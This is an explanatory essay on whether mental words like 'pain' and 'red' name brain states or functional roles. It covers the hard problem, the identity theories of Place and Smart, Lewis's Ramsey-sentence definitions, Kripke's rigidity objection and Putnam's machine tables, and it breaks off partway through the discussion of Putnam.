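# Do mental words name patterns in the brain as program variables name states of a computer? A physicalist account of consciousness

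## The claim and the problem it is meant to solve

One physicalist account of consciousness holds that words such as "red" and "pain" name brain states, or the roles those states play, much as a variable in a computer program names a state of the machine that runs it. Its defenders add that once someone has described the state and its role, no further fact about the experience remains to explain. The account draws on two theories developed in the 1950s and 1960s. Identity theory holds that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Functionalism holds that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. Critics of both theories object that even a complete description of neurons or causal roles seems to leave out how red looks and how pain feels.

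A small Python program on Brian Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering roughly illustrates the account. It takes in a wavelength, prints that it sees red, and then prints "yes" in answer to a stored question about whether seeing red feels like something, though its internal code for the colour is only an arbitrary label.

### Experience, qualia and physicalism

A mental state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. This wording goes back to a 1974 paper by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. For example, there is something it is like to run one's fingers over sandpaper or to smell a skunk. Looking at a bright turquoise patch feels different from looking at a dull brown one. Philosophers call the felt quality of such an experience a quale (plural qualia).

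Philosophers use the word "qualia" in several senses, which has caused a good deal of confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry starts from the broad sense just given, in which it is hard to deny that qualia exist, since red does look some way to the person seeing it. Some writers have instead meant the properties of sense-data, the non-physical inner pictures they believed people view whenever they see anything. Others mean features of an experience that represent nothing and that alone make it feel as it does. Daniel Dennett, the best-known critic of qualia, has used the word more narrowly still, for nonphysical qualities that can't be put into words and that the person who has them can't be mistaken about. A physicalist who denies that qualia exist may be rejecting only qualia in Dennett's sense, and can still accept them in the broad sense.

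Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is either physical or fixed by the physical facts. The Open University course *Introducing consciousness* separates a claim about stuff from a claim about properties. The claim about stuff, in a line the course borrows from the philosopher John Haugeland, is that "if you took away all the atoms, nothing would be left behind". Most philosophers of mind now accept this claim, including some who call themselves non-physicalists. They disagree about properties. The facts about a person's molecules and how they fit together settle whether that person has a digestive system. A physicalist thinks that they settle everything else about the person too, including whether the person is in pain. A property dualist thinks that they leave at least one thing about the person unsettled, and that a world could match this one molecule for molecule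 and still differ in that respect.

Physicalism does not require one kind of physical state for each kind of mental state. Blood group O comes down to the same molecular composition in everybody who has it, but digestive systems involve quite different structures in different animals, and an alien with an unfamiliar brain chemistry might still get headaches. In such cases one role has several fillers, a filler being the physical state that plays the role in a given creature. (Philosophers also say "realizer" or "occupant".)

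### The hard problem

The name "hard problem" comes from *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers 1995), which begins with problems that Chalmers calls easy, such as how a brain discriminates and categorises stimuli, how it integrates information, how people can report on their own mental states, how attention works, and what separates waking from sleep. They are only relatively easy, and Chalmers guessed that the details would take a century or two. He calls them easy because each asks for an explanation of a function, in the broad sense of any causal role in producing behaviour, and a function is explained by finding the mechanism that performs it. Once researchers know how the brain retrieves information about its own states and passes it on to speech, they have explained reportability. Someone who accepted that mechanism but still asked for an explanation of reportability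 would have misunderstood what the word means.

Genes are the standard example of a successful identification. A gene is whatever transmits hereditary traits, and biologists discovered that stretches of DNA do this, so genes are stretches of DNA. Someone who accepts this can't sensibly object that biologists still haven't shown how DNA can be a gene.

Chalmers argued that this kind of explanation fails for experience. Suppose scientists had a complete theory of how the visual system picks out certain wavelengths, categorizes them and makes the result available to memory and speech. One could still ask, without misunderstanding any word, why all this comes with a sensation of vivid red instead of going on "in the dark". The hard problem is to explain why experience accompanies physical processes at all, and why this experience rather than another. Howell and Alter (2009), in *Hard problem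 of consciousness*, illustrate the second question with pain. Even if we found what it is in the body that nerve stimulation causes and that in turn causes recoil and avoidance, we could still ask why that role goes with hurting rather than itching.

Chalmers applied the argument to scientific theories of the day. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed that oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cerebral cortex are the basis of consciousness, partly because synchronised firing might explain binding, the process by which the brain joins an object's colour and shape after handling them on separate pathways. An explanation of binding would be worth having, but it would leave open why binding should feel like anything. Koch had said much the same in a 1992 interview, when he suggested that researchers leave subjective feelings aside for the time being and start with visual awareness. Bernard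 Baars had proposed that the contents of consciousness are held in a global workspace, a kind of shared blackboard that many specialised processes in the brain can read. Chalmers again asked why wide availability should give rise to experience. Defenders of the workspace theory can reply, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* explains, that being available in this way is what it means for a state to be conscious. The dispute is mostly about whether that reply is a discovery about consciousness or changes the subject.

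Physicalists often compare the hard problem to vitalism, the mistaken view that no physical mechanism could account for life. Chalmers replies that vitalists doubted whether mechanisms could perform the functions of living things, such as reproduction, and that this doubt disappeared once biochemistry showed they could. People who press the hard problem, by contrast, accept that neurons can perform the functions of a mind. The distinction is fair, but the reply assumes that experience is something other than a set of functions, which Dennett denies. Chalmers accuses philosophers who equate experience with a capacity to discriminate and report of avoiding the question. They think that this capacity, described in enough detail, is all there is to explain. The analogy with life therefore settles little, because how each side interprets it depends on its view of experience.

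The question can still puzzle people who think they know the answer. In *My Confusions about the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, Tomasik (2014) thinks the reductive physicalist answer is probably right, but still describes lying awake asking what this "subjective experience" thing is.

### Four things called "red"

The word "red" makes the dispute harder to follow because people apply it to at least four things: the surface of a tomato, the light that travels from the tomato to the eye (which a physicist can describe by its wavelengths), the experience a person has on seeing the tomato, and the word "red" itself, along with the concept it expresses.

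These can occur separately. A flashbulb leaves a red after-image where no red surface exists. A person blind from birth can learn to say that tomatoes are red without ever having experienced red. A computer could sort red things from green ones by their light, but the computer scientist McDermott observes, in stating the hard problem, that at first glance neither colour would seem to look "a certain way" to the computer.

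People have long disagreed about whether the word "colour" should name something in objects or something in experience. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought it almost a truism that colour is a sensation, and the psychologist Stephen Palmer holds that neither objects nor lights have colour in anything like the way people experience it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* (1997) entry contrasts this view with the ordinary practice of calling lemons yellow and rubies red, which works well and which children learn from examples. Alex Byrne and David Hilbert accordingly start from a property that tomatoes and strawberries both appear to have, the one English speakers call "red", and ask whether the fruit really has it. Levine (1998), in *Physicalism and objective colour*, distinguishes objective colour, which belongs to things, from subjective colour, which belongs to experience.

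The view that "red" names a brain pattern applies to the word only when people use it for the experience of red, not for the colour of objects such as tomatoes. It does not imply that a surgeon could find a patch of red among the neurons of somebody looking at a tomato, because a pattern of activity can be the experience of red without being red itself. Since "red" primarily describes objects, the brain state needs a longer name, such as "the experience of red" or "how red looks". "Pain" already names an experience, which may be one reason philosophers use it so often as their example.

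### Three claims that can come apart

The view combines a claim about meaning, a claim about reality and a claim about explanation. Critics often attack one and think they have dealt with all three.

The meaning claim is that mental words name states identified by what they do. In the deliberately simple example given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) entry, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and (unless some stronger desire interferes) wincing or moaning. On this account, any creature in a state with that role is in pain, whatever it is made of. Some functionalists do not offer this as an analysis of the word "pain". They leave it to psychology to discover the role, as chemists discovered what water is, and do not claim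 that competent speakers could have worked it out from the word's meaning.

According to the reality claim, the states that mental words name are physical or computational patterns. In the stock example, activity in nerve cells called C-fibres plays the pain role in human beings. Computational functionalism holds that the relevant roles are computational, so what matters about that activity is the computation it carries out. The reality claim does not follow from the meaning claim, because a description of causes and effects does not limit what sort of thing has them. The states of an immaterial soul could in principle fill the pain role, and functionalism is officially neutral between physicalism and dualism. To reach the reality claim, physicalists add the premise that whatever plays such roles in the actual world is overwhelmingly likely to be physical. One can also hold the reality claim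 without the meaning claim. Scientists discovered that heat is the motion of molecules by investigating heat, and they could not have discovered it by reflecting on the word.

The explanation claim is that nothing then remains to be explained, and physicalists disagree about it. Dennett accepts it. Others, including Brian Loar and David Papineau, think that experience is wholly physical but that no one could deduce what it is like from a physical description. They accept the explanatory gap, the apparent failure of any physical description to show why a state feels as it does, and attribute it to the special concepts people use to think about their own experiences. The Open University course argues that if consciousness is physical, a detailed description of the right physical properties should make it obvious that consciousness must be present, just as a description of a television's components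 makes it obvious that the set can show moving pictures. This argument would rule out Loar's and Papineau's position, because it implies that consciousness is physical only if it can be explained in physical terms.

The television may be a poor guide, however. The power to show moving pictures is already a function, so a list of parts and what they do will account for it. The gene case works for the same reason. It starts from an analysis of what a gene is in terms of what it does, and experiments then show that DNA does it. Without the analysis, the identity of genes with DNA might still be true, but nobody could derive it from facts about the mechanism alone. The usual argument for the explanation claim therefore depends on the meaning claim, which must hold for words like "pain" and "how red looks" as well as for words like "memory". Chalmers denies that any description of a function captures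 what words like "pain" and "how red looks" are about. Neuroscientists can strengthen the reality claim by finding better candidates for the fillers, but it is much less clear that any result of theirs could show that describing a filler and its role is enough to explain a mental state.

### The rivals, and what philosophers think

Dualists hold that experience is something in addition to the physical. Few of them now believe in souls. Chalmers, for example, defends a "naturalistic dualism" that adds experience to the basic features of the world, with laws tying it to physical processes. Nineteenth-century physicists similarly added electric charge when mechanics could not account for electromagnetism. Panpsychists hold that everything is conscious to some degree, so experience never has to arise from wholly unconscious matter.

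Illusionism is the view that experience seems to have special felt qualities but does not. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) describes it as denying the phenomenal properties that philosophers have traditionally thought make experience conscious, and notes that critics take it to deny consciousness itself. As Irvine and Sprevak (2018) explain in *Eliminativism about consciousness*, eliminativists do deny that consciousness exists, or at least want serious science to stop talking about it.

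The most recent large poll of professional philosophers, PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, dates from 2020 and covers 1,785 respondents. About 1,000 of them answered the more specialised questions on consciousness and the hard problem. One question is about zombies, imagined beings that are physically identical to people but have no conscious experience.

| Question | Answer | Accept or lean towards |
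|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Functionalism | 33.0% |
| | Dualism | 22.0% |
| | Identity theory | 13.3% |
| | Panpsychism | 7.5% |
| | Eliminativism | 4.5% |
| Mind | Physicalism | 51.9% |
| | Non-physicalism | 32.1% |
| Is there a hard problem? | Yes | 62.4% |
| | No | 29.8% |
| Zombies | Inconceivable | 16.4% |
| | Conceivable but not metaphysically possible | 36.5% |
| | Metaphysically possible | 24.4% |

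Respondents could endorse more than one answer, and on consciousness 29% gave some other reply. Functionalism is the most popular view of consciousness, but even functionalism and identity theory together total less than half. A narrow majority accepts physicalism, and a larger majority thinks there is a hard problem. If the philosophers who answered the hard-problem question resemble the rest, at least one in seven must both accept physicalism and think there is a hard problem. The most popular answer on zombies, that they are conceivable but impossible, fits that combination, because a philosopher who gives it can accept that experience is physical and still doubt that a physical description will ever make it obvious why.

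## How a mental word can name a brain state

People reported aches and after-images for thousands of years without knowing what the brain does. Aristotle thought it cooled the body. If "ache" names a brain state, these people were naming brain states without realising it, and a defender of the view has to explain how they could do so.

### Two descriptions of one thing

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), U. T. Place started from behaviourism, the view that mental words describe behaviour or dispositions to behave. He accepted this view for words such as "believe" and "want". But behaviourism treats an itch as a temporary tendency to scratch, and Place thought that talk of sensations and mental images had to be about something going on inside the person. He denied that this leads to dualism.

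Place's defence depends on two uses of the word "is". Anyone who understands the words can see that a square is an equilateral rectangle, but someone has to look to find out that a man's table is an old packing case. In both cases one could add "and nothing else", because each phrase describes the whole thing. One can suppose without contradiction that the man has a table but no packing case, yet nobody infers from this that the table and the packing case must be two objects. Place suspected that philosophers who ruled out the possibility that mental states are brain processes were making that inference. They saw no contradiction in supposing that a person is in pain while nothing happens in the brain, and concluded that pain must be something other than a brain process.

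The comparison is imperfect, because only a few tables are packing cases, whereas Place's claim covers every conscious state. If every table in the world were a packing case, "table" would come to mean a kind of packing case. If sensations are always brain processes, one might likewise expect "sensation" to imply "brain process" by now. Place replied that two words stay independent in meaning when people can hardly ever make the observations needed to apply both at once. From a distance, a cloud is a fleecy mass with a changing shape. Someone inside it sees only droplets and calls it fog. The meaning of "cloud" therefore never came to include droplets, even though a cloud is just a mass of droplets.

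An observer can travel into a cloud and see that it is a mass of droplets, but cannot find electric charges by staring at lightning or nerve impulses by attending to a pain. Place asked what justifies saying that there is only one event in such cases. Correlation is not enough, since the tides are correlated with the phases of the moon but are not identical to them. Place answered that scientists identify lightning with a motion of electric charges because that motion, given the rest of physics, explains why people see a flash. Consciousness would likewise turn out to be a brain process if the brain process explained what people report when they introspect. A dualist can object that this standard is too low. Chalmers counts explaining such reports among the easy problems, so on his view neuroscientists could meet Place's standard without addressing the hard problem.

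The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had been a more thorough behaviourist than Place, but accepted the identity theory after discussions with him and with C. B. Martin. In *The Two Davids and Australian Materialism*, Fisher (2022) writes that the breakthrough came when they realised that the theory does not claim that sentences about the mind can be translated into sentences about the brain. Some philosophers of the time assumed that if sentences about one sort of thing could not be translated into sentences about another, the two things must be distinct. Nations are a counterexample, because a nation is nothing over and above its citizens, yet nobody can translate every statement about a nation into statements about its citizens.

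Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, claimed only that when people report an ache, what they are reporting is in fact a brain process. He compared this with the Evening Star and the Morning Star. Both phrases name the planet Venus, but someone could use "the Evening Star" correctly without having heard of the Morning Star. Smart thought the contrary view owed some of its appeal to a bad theory of meaning, on which a word's meaning is the thing it names, as "Fido" might seem to mean the dog. On that theory, two names for one thing would have to mean the same.

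He also insisted that he meant strict identity. Correlation requires two distinct things. A detective can correlate footprints with a burglar, but can't correlate Bill Sikes the burglar with himself. So a scientist who says only that pains are correlated with certain brain processes leaves open the possibility that pains are something beyond those processes.

### The objection Smart found hardest

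The Venus example also suggests a difficulty. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" pick out the planet by different properties, roughly that people see it at dawn and that they see it at dusk. Suppose that "my yellowish-orange after-image experience" and "brain process N" also pick out one thing, the second by a physical property. The everyday phrase must pick it out by some other property, and the obvious candidate is how the experience seems to the person having it, which is not part of any description of neurons. The identity theorist would then have eliminated non-physical processes but admitted non-physical properties. Smart thought that Max Black had first put this objection to him, and it was the one he was least confident of having answered.

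Place had already answered a cruder version of this objection. A person can have a green after-image when nothing in the room or the brain is green. People learn to describe the things around them before they learn to describe their experiences, so somebody who reports a green after-image is saying that the experience is of the sort people normally have when they look at something green. Place used the term "phenomenological fallacy" for the mistake of treating a description of how things look as a description of objects inside the mind, such as a green patch on an internal cinema screen.

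Smart turned this idea into a paraphrase. On his account, "I see a yellowish-orange after-image" means roughly that something is going on that resembles what goes on when the speaker is awake, has open eyes and really is looking at an orange in good light. The paraphrase describes the experience only by its resemblance to another one.

Smart called this wording topic-neutral because it leaves open whether the process occurs in the brain or in something nonphysical. The speaker need not have an opinion. Similarly, a person who has never heard of doctors can truly report that someone is in the room when the doctor is, and that "someone" is the doctor, not a second person. The paraphrase answers Black's objection in the same way. The everyday phrase does pick out the brain process by a property that neuroscientists don't mention, but that property is a resemblance to other processes, which a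 brain process can have as easily as anything else.

The answer would fail if colour words for objects were themselves defined by sensations, for instance if "This is red" meant that it produces red sensations. Smart therefore explained those words by what people can tell apart. Calling something red roughly means that a person with normal colour vision would not easily pick it out of a clump of geranium petals, but would pick it out of a clump of lettuce leaves. He did not offer this as an exact definition, since a child can learn "red" without hearing of geraniums.

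Smart acknowledged that his answer has a weak point, which is that people must be able to report that one experience is like another without being able to say how. He was not sure that they can. There is some reason to think so, since people often see that two faces are alike before they can say what makes them alike. But a critic will reply that in the case of the after-image people do know how the two experiences are alike, namely in how they look. If so, the paraphrase has left out the property that the objection was about.

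The paraphrase was meant to show only that the identity theory could be true. To show that it is true, Smart appealed to simplicity. He conceded that no experiment could decide between his theory and epiphenomenalism, the view that brain processes cause experiences, which have no effects. He compared that view with Philip Gosse's claim that the earth began about 4000 B.C. with fossils already in the rocks. No evidence can refute Gosse's claim, but it leaves millions of facts unexplained, and Smart thought epiphenomenalism had much the same fault.

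### From resemblance to causes and effects

David Lewis wanted a stronger argument for the identity theory, one whose conclusion people would have to accept if they accepted its premises. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966) he used the example of a combination lock for a bicycle chain. People understand "unlocked" as the state that setting the right combination typically causes, and that typically causes the lock to open when someone pulls it gently. Someone who takes the lock apart may find a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open. So for these locks, being unlocked is having the slots in line. This identification follows from what "unlocked" means and how the lock works, so nobody has to choose it for the sake of simplicity.

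Lewis's argument for experiences has the same form. M is a mental state, N is a neural state, and R is a causal role:

1. M = the occupant of role R (by the definition of M).
2. N = the occupant of role R (by physiology).
3. Therefore M = N.

The conclusion follows because two things identical with a third are identical with each other, so any dispute must be about the premises. The premise about M is a version of the meaning claim, applied to pains and colour experiences. Lewis presented it as a generalisation of Smart's paraphrase, which likened an experience to what goes on in certain typical circumstances. Lewis required these circumstances to be causes or effects of the experience, not mere accompaniments, and allowed them to include other experiences. This made room for introspection, since the typical effects of an experience could now include the person's awareness of having it.

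The change also helps with exact translation, which Smart had given up. "I have a pain" can't mean that what is going on in me is like what goes on when a pin sticks into me, because somebody could acquire the concept of pain without any mention of pins. Lewis agreed, but thought the problem was the choice of example. He thought the same objection couldn't be made to a formula that mentioned damage to the skin as the cause.

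Lewis had no neuroscience to cite for the premise about N, so he argued by elimination. He assumed that physical events have only physical explanations. Wincing and speaking are physical events, and they are among the effects that define pain, so whatever plays the role of pain must be physical. States of the nervous system were the only candidates he could think of. Defining experiences by their effects also gave him an argument against epiphenomenalism. If an experience is by definition something that causes behaviour, then a nonphysical by-product that causes nothing isn't an experience, however reliably it accompanies one. Lewis compared such a by-product to a "power on" light, which is lit whenever the motor runs but does nothing to make it run.

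"Pain" and "N" still differ in meaning on this account, because "pain" picks out the state by what it does and "N" by describing it in detail. People can therefore understand "pain" without knowing neuroscience, just as they can understand "unlocked" without having seen the inside of a lock.

### How a theory can define its own words

A mind has many more interesting states than a bicycle lock, and everyday descriptions of each mental state mention others. Pain causes a desire for relief, and that desire leads to action only in combination with beliefs. A definition of "pain" that uses "desire" looks circular if the definition of "desire" uses "pain". *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) showed how to define all such words at once, and introduced the method with a detective story.

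Suppose a detective tells a group of listeners that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Among other things, he says that X was once Body's business partner, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and that X handed Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The listeners can follow the story without being told who X, Y and Z are, because each letter simply means whoever did the things the detective attributes to it. If they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit the story, in that order, and that no other three people do, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

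Lewis calls "X", "Y" and "Z" T-terms because a theory introduces them. All the other words in the story, such as "attic", "partner" and "because", are O-terms, where O stands for "old" or "original". O-terms are the words that everyone understood beforehand, and they need not be words for things people can observe.

The general method takes four steps.

1. Write the whole theory as one long sentence, T[t], where t stands for the list of new names.
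2. Replace each new name with a variable, which gives T[x]. Only old words remain. (These are the variables of logic. They mark places in a sentence and store nothing, unlike the variables in a program.)
3. Put "there are some things x such that" in front, which gives ∃x T[x]. This is the theory's Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. In the detective's case it begins "There are three people such that the first was Body's partner ...".
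4. Define the new names as names for the things that make T[x] true, provided that only one set of things does. In symbols, t = ɿx T[x], where the upside-down letter means "the one and only".

Once the names are defined this way, identifications can be deduced. Suppose investigators find some things r that they can describe in other terms, and T[r] is true. If the theory is true of no other set of things, it follows that t = r. The Ramsey sentence carries almost as much information as the original theory. The detective could have said "there are three people such that" instead of using the letters, and it would have made little difference.

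Lewis then treated everyday psychology as a theory of this kind. It consists of what everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, about how stimuli, mental states and behaviour affect one another, together with truths such as that toothache is a kind of pain. Its T-terms include "pain", "belief" and "the experience of red". The definition is not circular, because it replaces all the mental words with variables at once, leaving none to be defined separately.

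Lewis knew that nobody had invented everyday psychology to explain behaviour. He called the story of its invention a myth, but a good one if mental words mean what they would have meant had it been true. He assumed that they do as a working hypothesis, and admitted that he had not tested it. His one piece of evidence was that many philosophers had found behaviourism at least plausible, which would make sense if the links between mental states and behaviour are part of what mental words mean. This support is fairly weak, because a philosopher who thinks that "pain" also means a certain feeling could agree that causes and effects are part of the word's meaning.

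### A small theory of seeing red

Four everyday truths are enough to illustrate the method for colour. The new terms are "the experience of red" and "the belief that something red is there", each treated as a single name, and all the other words are old.

| Everyday truth | The same with variables |
|---|---|
| Fresh blood or a ripe tomato, in good light before a person's open eyes, typically causes the experience of red. | Fresh blood or a ripe tomato, in good light before a person's open eyes, typically causes x. |
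| Grass in the same position typically does not cause the experience of red. | Grass in the same position typically does not cause x. |
| The experience of red typically causes the belief that something red is there. | x typically causes y. |
| English speakers with that belief typically say "red" when someone asks what colour the thing is. | English speakers in state y typically say "red" when someone asks what colour the thing is. |

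The Ramsey sentence is that there are states x and y for which all four lines on the right are true. The experience of red is defined as the x, and the belief as the y, in the only pair of states that makes those lines true. Suppose neuroscientists find that the only such pair is a firing pattern N1 in the visual cortex and a pattern N2 elsewhere in the brain. Then the experience of red is N1. The scientists needed to know only the causes and effects of N1, and did not have to work out from it what it is like to see red.

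The tomato, the blood and the grass are essential. Without them, we might define the experience of red as the state that red things typically cause, and red as the surface property that typically causes the experience of red. In *Naming the Colours*, Lewis (1997) says that these definitions could both be correct, but that together they are useless to anyone who needs to learn both terms. He considers replacing "red" and "the experience of red" with variables. This worked for the detective, but here it leaves only the claim that some surface property typically causes some inner experience, which fits green and the experience of green just as well.

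Examples solve the problem, but only if everybody knows them. Pillar boxes are a poor example of red because they are red in England but green in Ballybunnion, Ireland, and blue in New Haven. Blood, well-watered leaves, the sky and flames are better examples. Once a few colours are fixed, people can identify others by comparison, as when they describe orange as a reddish yellow. Lewis thought it was partly luck that we have such examples. He imagined a future in which leaves have vanished, pollution turns the sky every colour, and people live in protective armour that hides their blood. He thought that they could still talk about colours.

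Some philosophers think that each colour experience has a simple nature that anyone who has the experience grasps at once. This would be enough to tell red from green without examples such as blood and tomatoes. Lewis, as a materialist, could not use that solution. On his account, "the experience of red" names N1 through those examples, and how N1 feels plays no separate part.

### When nothing fits the role, or two things do

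If no three people even come close to fitting the detective's story, then "X", "Y" and "Z" name nobody, just as "the moon of Venus" names nothing. They still have a meaning, because the listeners know whom the letters would have named if the story had been true. By the same reasoning, if no states came close to doing what everyday psychology attributes to pains and beliefs, nobody would ever have been in pain or believed anything. Lewis accepted this consequence. He thought it true by definition that either pains don't exist or most of what everyone knows about them is right, and he saw no serious risk that they don't exist.

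Plum, Peacock and Mustard might fit the story, but Green, White and Scarlet might fit it equally well. In 1972 Lewis was inclined to say that the letters would again name nobody, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. He softened this view in 1997, suggesting that a name with two candidates is indeterminate between them if they are similar and names nothing if they are very different.

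The small theory of seeing red has this problem, because a state of the retina fits the role of x as well as N1 does. Blood typically causes a certain pattern of activity in the retina, grass does not, and that pattern helps to cause the belief that something red is there. Adding a fifth truth, that people can have the experience of red in dreams with their eyes shut, would exclude the state of the retina. But several stages of processing in the brain might still fit, and everyday knowledge may not be detailed enough for us to choose among them. The phrase "the experience of red" could then be slightly indeterminate, as "the foot of the mountain" is.

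Such descriptions usually fit only approximately. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, the story is true of nobody, but no one would conclude that X, Y and Z don't exist. The letters name the three people who best fit the story, provided that they fit it well enough and nobody else fits it equally well. To allow for such mistakes, Lewis required only that most of the everyday truths about the mind hold. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, describes this as settling for a state that deserves the name well enough, even if not perfectly.

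One could also require certain claims to be true for mental words to name anything. Many people think that nobody can believe that they are in pain and be wrong. Lewis did not commit himself to this view, but he showed how his method could accommodate it. Suppose that no states count as even a near fit if the belief ever occurs without the pain. Someone whose states broke this rule would then have neither pain nor the belief, and indeed no mental states at all, because either all the mental words name something or none do. It is odd to say this of a person who is groaning and asking for help, which is a reason to allow exceptions to the rule.

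### Kripke's objection

Place and Smart both said that experiences are brain processes but might not have been. Smart considered the objection that he could imagine being turned to stone and still having aches and pains. He replied that he could also imagine that lightning is not an electrical discharge, although it is. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) argued that this reply rests on a misunderstanding of identity.

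Kripke calls a term rigid if it names the same thing in every possible situation in which it names anything. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, because somebody else might have invented them. The first Postmaster General was therefore the inventor of bifocals, but might not have been. A true identity between rigid names, however, is necessary. In *Kripke on Mind Body Identity*, Soames (2015) gives a case in which one person names a present headache "H" and a neuroscientist names the stimulation of a certain nerve fibre "C-Stim". If H is C-Stim, there is only one thing here, and it could not have failed to be itself, even though it took a neuroscientist to discover the identity.

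Kripke held that "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" are both rigid names for kinds of state. If pain is C-fibre stimulation, then neither could occur without the other. Yet it seems that a person's C-fibres could have fired without any pain, and that the person could have been in pain without any C-fibres. An identity theorist therefore has to show that these are not real possibilities, rather than grant them as Smart did.

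For other scientific identities, it is easy to explain why they seem contingent. Heat is the motion of molecules, and Kripke thought this was necessary too, though it seems that it might have turned out otherwise. He explained the appearance by distinguishing heat from the sensation of heat. Creatures with different nerves might not have felt warm near fast-moving molecules, or might have felt warm near something else. People mistake this real possibility for the possibility that heat might not have been molecular motion. The same explanation works for Smart's example of lightning. People who try to imagine lightning without an electrical discharge are imagining a flash that looks just like lightning but has another cause.

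The explanation fails for pain, because pain and the sensation of pain are the same thing. Something can feel exactly like heat without being heat, but anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. Kripke illustrated the difference by describing what God would have had to do. To create heat, God had only to set molecules moving, though for anyone to feel it as heat he also had to create creatures with the right sensations. To create C-fibre stimulation, he had only to make creatures whose C-fibres could fire. It seems that he then had to do something more to make them feel it as pain, rather than as a tickle, as warmth or not at all. But if pain were C-fibre stimulation, creating the stimulation would already have created the pain.

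Kripke did not regard this as a proof. He said that the usual ways of explaining away the appearance fail, but allowed that there might be others. His argument is most effective against Place and Smart, who relied on the comparison with lightning and assumed that the identity could have been false. A physicalist can accept that pain is necessarily the brain state and trace the illusion to how people think about their own experiences, as those who accept an explanatory gap do. Lewis instead denied that "pain" is rigid.

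### Whether "pain" must always name the same state

If "pain" means the state that plays the pain role, it works like "the inventor of bifocals". It names C-fibre stimulation if that is the state that plays the role, and it would have named another state if that one had played the role instead. It may even name different states in creatures with different brains. Both of Kripke's possibilities are then real. C-fibres could have fired without any pain if they had been connected to something else, and people could have been in pain without C-fibres if some other part of the body had done the same job. Neither possibility refutes "Pain is C-fibre stimulation", because the sentence would be true but not necessarily true.

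Kripke had anticipated this reply and thought it absurd. If a brain state is a pain only because of its role, then the pain a person now has could have existed without being a pain or any other mental state. Franklin could have existed without being an inventor, but Kripke found it incredible that a pain could have existed without being a pain. How absurd this seems depends on how one describes the state. It is not hard to believe that a burst of activity in some nerve fibres would not have hurt if the fibres had been wired differently, but the same suggestion sounds like nonsense when the state is described as "this pain". A follower of Lewis can therefore attribute some of the strength of Kripke's intuition to the description.

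Lewis also gave his own argument against rigidity in 1994. He asked readers to remember an occasion of severe pain, when some state was playing the pain role, and to imagine a situation as similar as possible except that a different state played the role. He thought that nobody could tell the two situations apart, or at least not without a laborious investigation. But if "pain" is rigid, it names only the state that actually played the role, so there was no pain in the imagined situation. Since anyone could tell severe pain from no pain, Lewis concluded that "pain" is not rigid.

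Pelman's *Metaphysics of Pain; Semantics of 'Pain'* shows that this argument depends on Lewis's assumption that two different kinds of state could feel exactly the same, which Kripke would deny. For Kripke, whatever feels like pain is pain, so two states that both feel like pain are the same kind of state in the respect that matters, and "pain" can name both even if it is rigid. Pelman argues that Kripke and Lewis both apply the word, in every possible situation, to all and only the states that feel like pain. They disagree about whether such a state could have existed without feeling that way. Lewis must say that it could, much as any president might not have been president. Pelman concludes that the question of rigidity can't settle the dispute, and leaves open whether pain is a physical state.

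That seems right about the word "pain", but it conceals a difference about the role. Pelman counts Lewis's "pain" as applying to everything that feels like pain because Lewis equates feeling like pain with playing the pain role. In his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) says that when people who believe in qualia talk about how pain feels, they are just talking about pain and various aspects of its functional role. So his reply to Kripke allows C-fibres to fire painlessly when they do not play the role, but it does not allow a state to play the whole role, with all the usual causes and effects, in a creature that feels nothing. Kripke's God could apparently have made such a creature, and people who think so will reject the premise, which Lewis admitted he had not tested, that pain is by definition the occupant of its role.

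## Whether a mental word names a role or the state that fills it

Lewis defined pain by its role and concluded that pain is a brain state. In a 1967 paper, Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, also explained pain by its role but concluded that it is not a brain state. They could disagree because the word "pain" might name either the role or the state that fills it.

Ned Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, illustrates the difference with sleeping pills. Two pills may contain different drugs, yet each contains something that causes sleep. That shared property is a role, filled by a barbiturate in one pill and by another drug in the other. Similarly, "pain" might name the condition of having some state or other that plays the pain role, which a person and an octopus could share. Or it might name the state that fills that role, which could be C-fibre activity in the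 person and something else in the octopus. Functionalists in the strict sense think the word names the role, and identity theorists think it names the filler. Lewis thought it names the filler, although philosophers often count him as a functionalist because he used the role to pick out the filler.

### Putnam's machines

Putnam's model came from the theory of computation. A machine table gives a machine's output and next state for every combination of current state and input. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* gives the table for a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

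| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to S2 | A Coke; go to S1 |
| Dime | A Coke; stay in S1 | A Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

Suppose the machine starts in S1. A customer puts in a nickel and gets nothing, but the machine moves to S2. A second nickel produces a Coke and returns the machine to S1. The two nickels have different results, so nobody could predict the output from the input alone. Behaviourists had the same problem with people, because whether somebody who expects rain takes an umbrella also depends on whether she wants to stay dry.

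The table describes S1 and S2 only by their relations to each other, to coins and to Cokes. S2 might be the position of a lever in one machine and an electric charge in another. On the crudest version of machine-state functionalism, S1 would be the desire for a dime and S2 the desire for a nickel. Nobody thinks a Coke machine wants anything, but the theory makes the same sort of claim about the much larger table that would describe a person.

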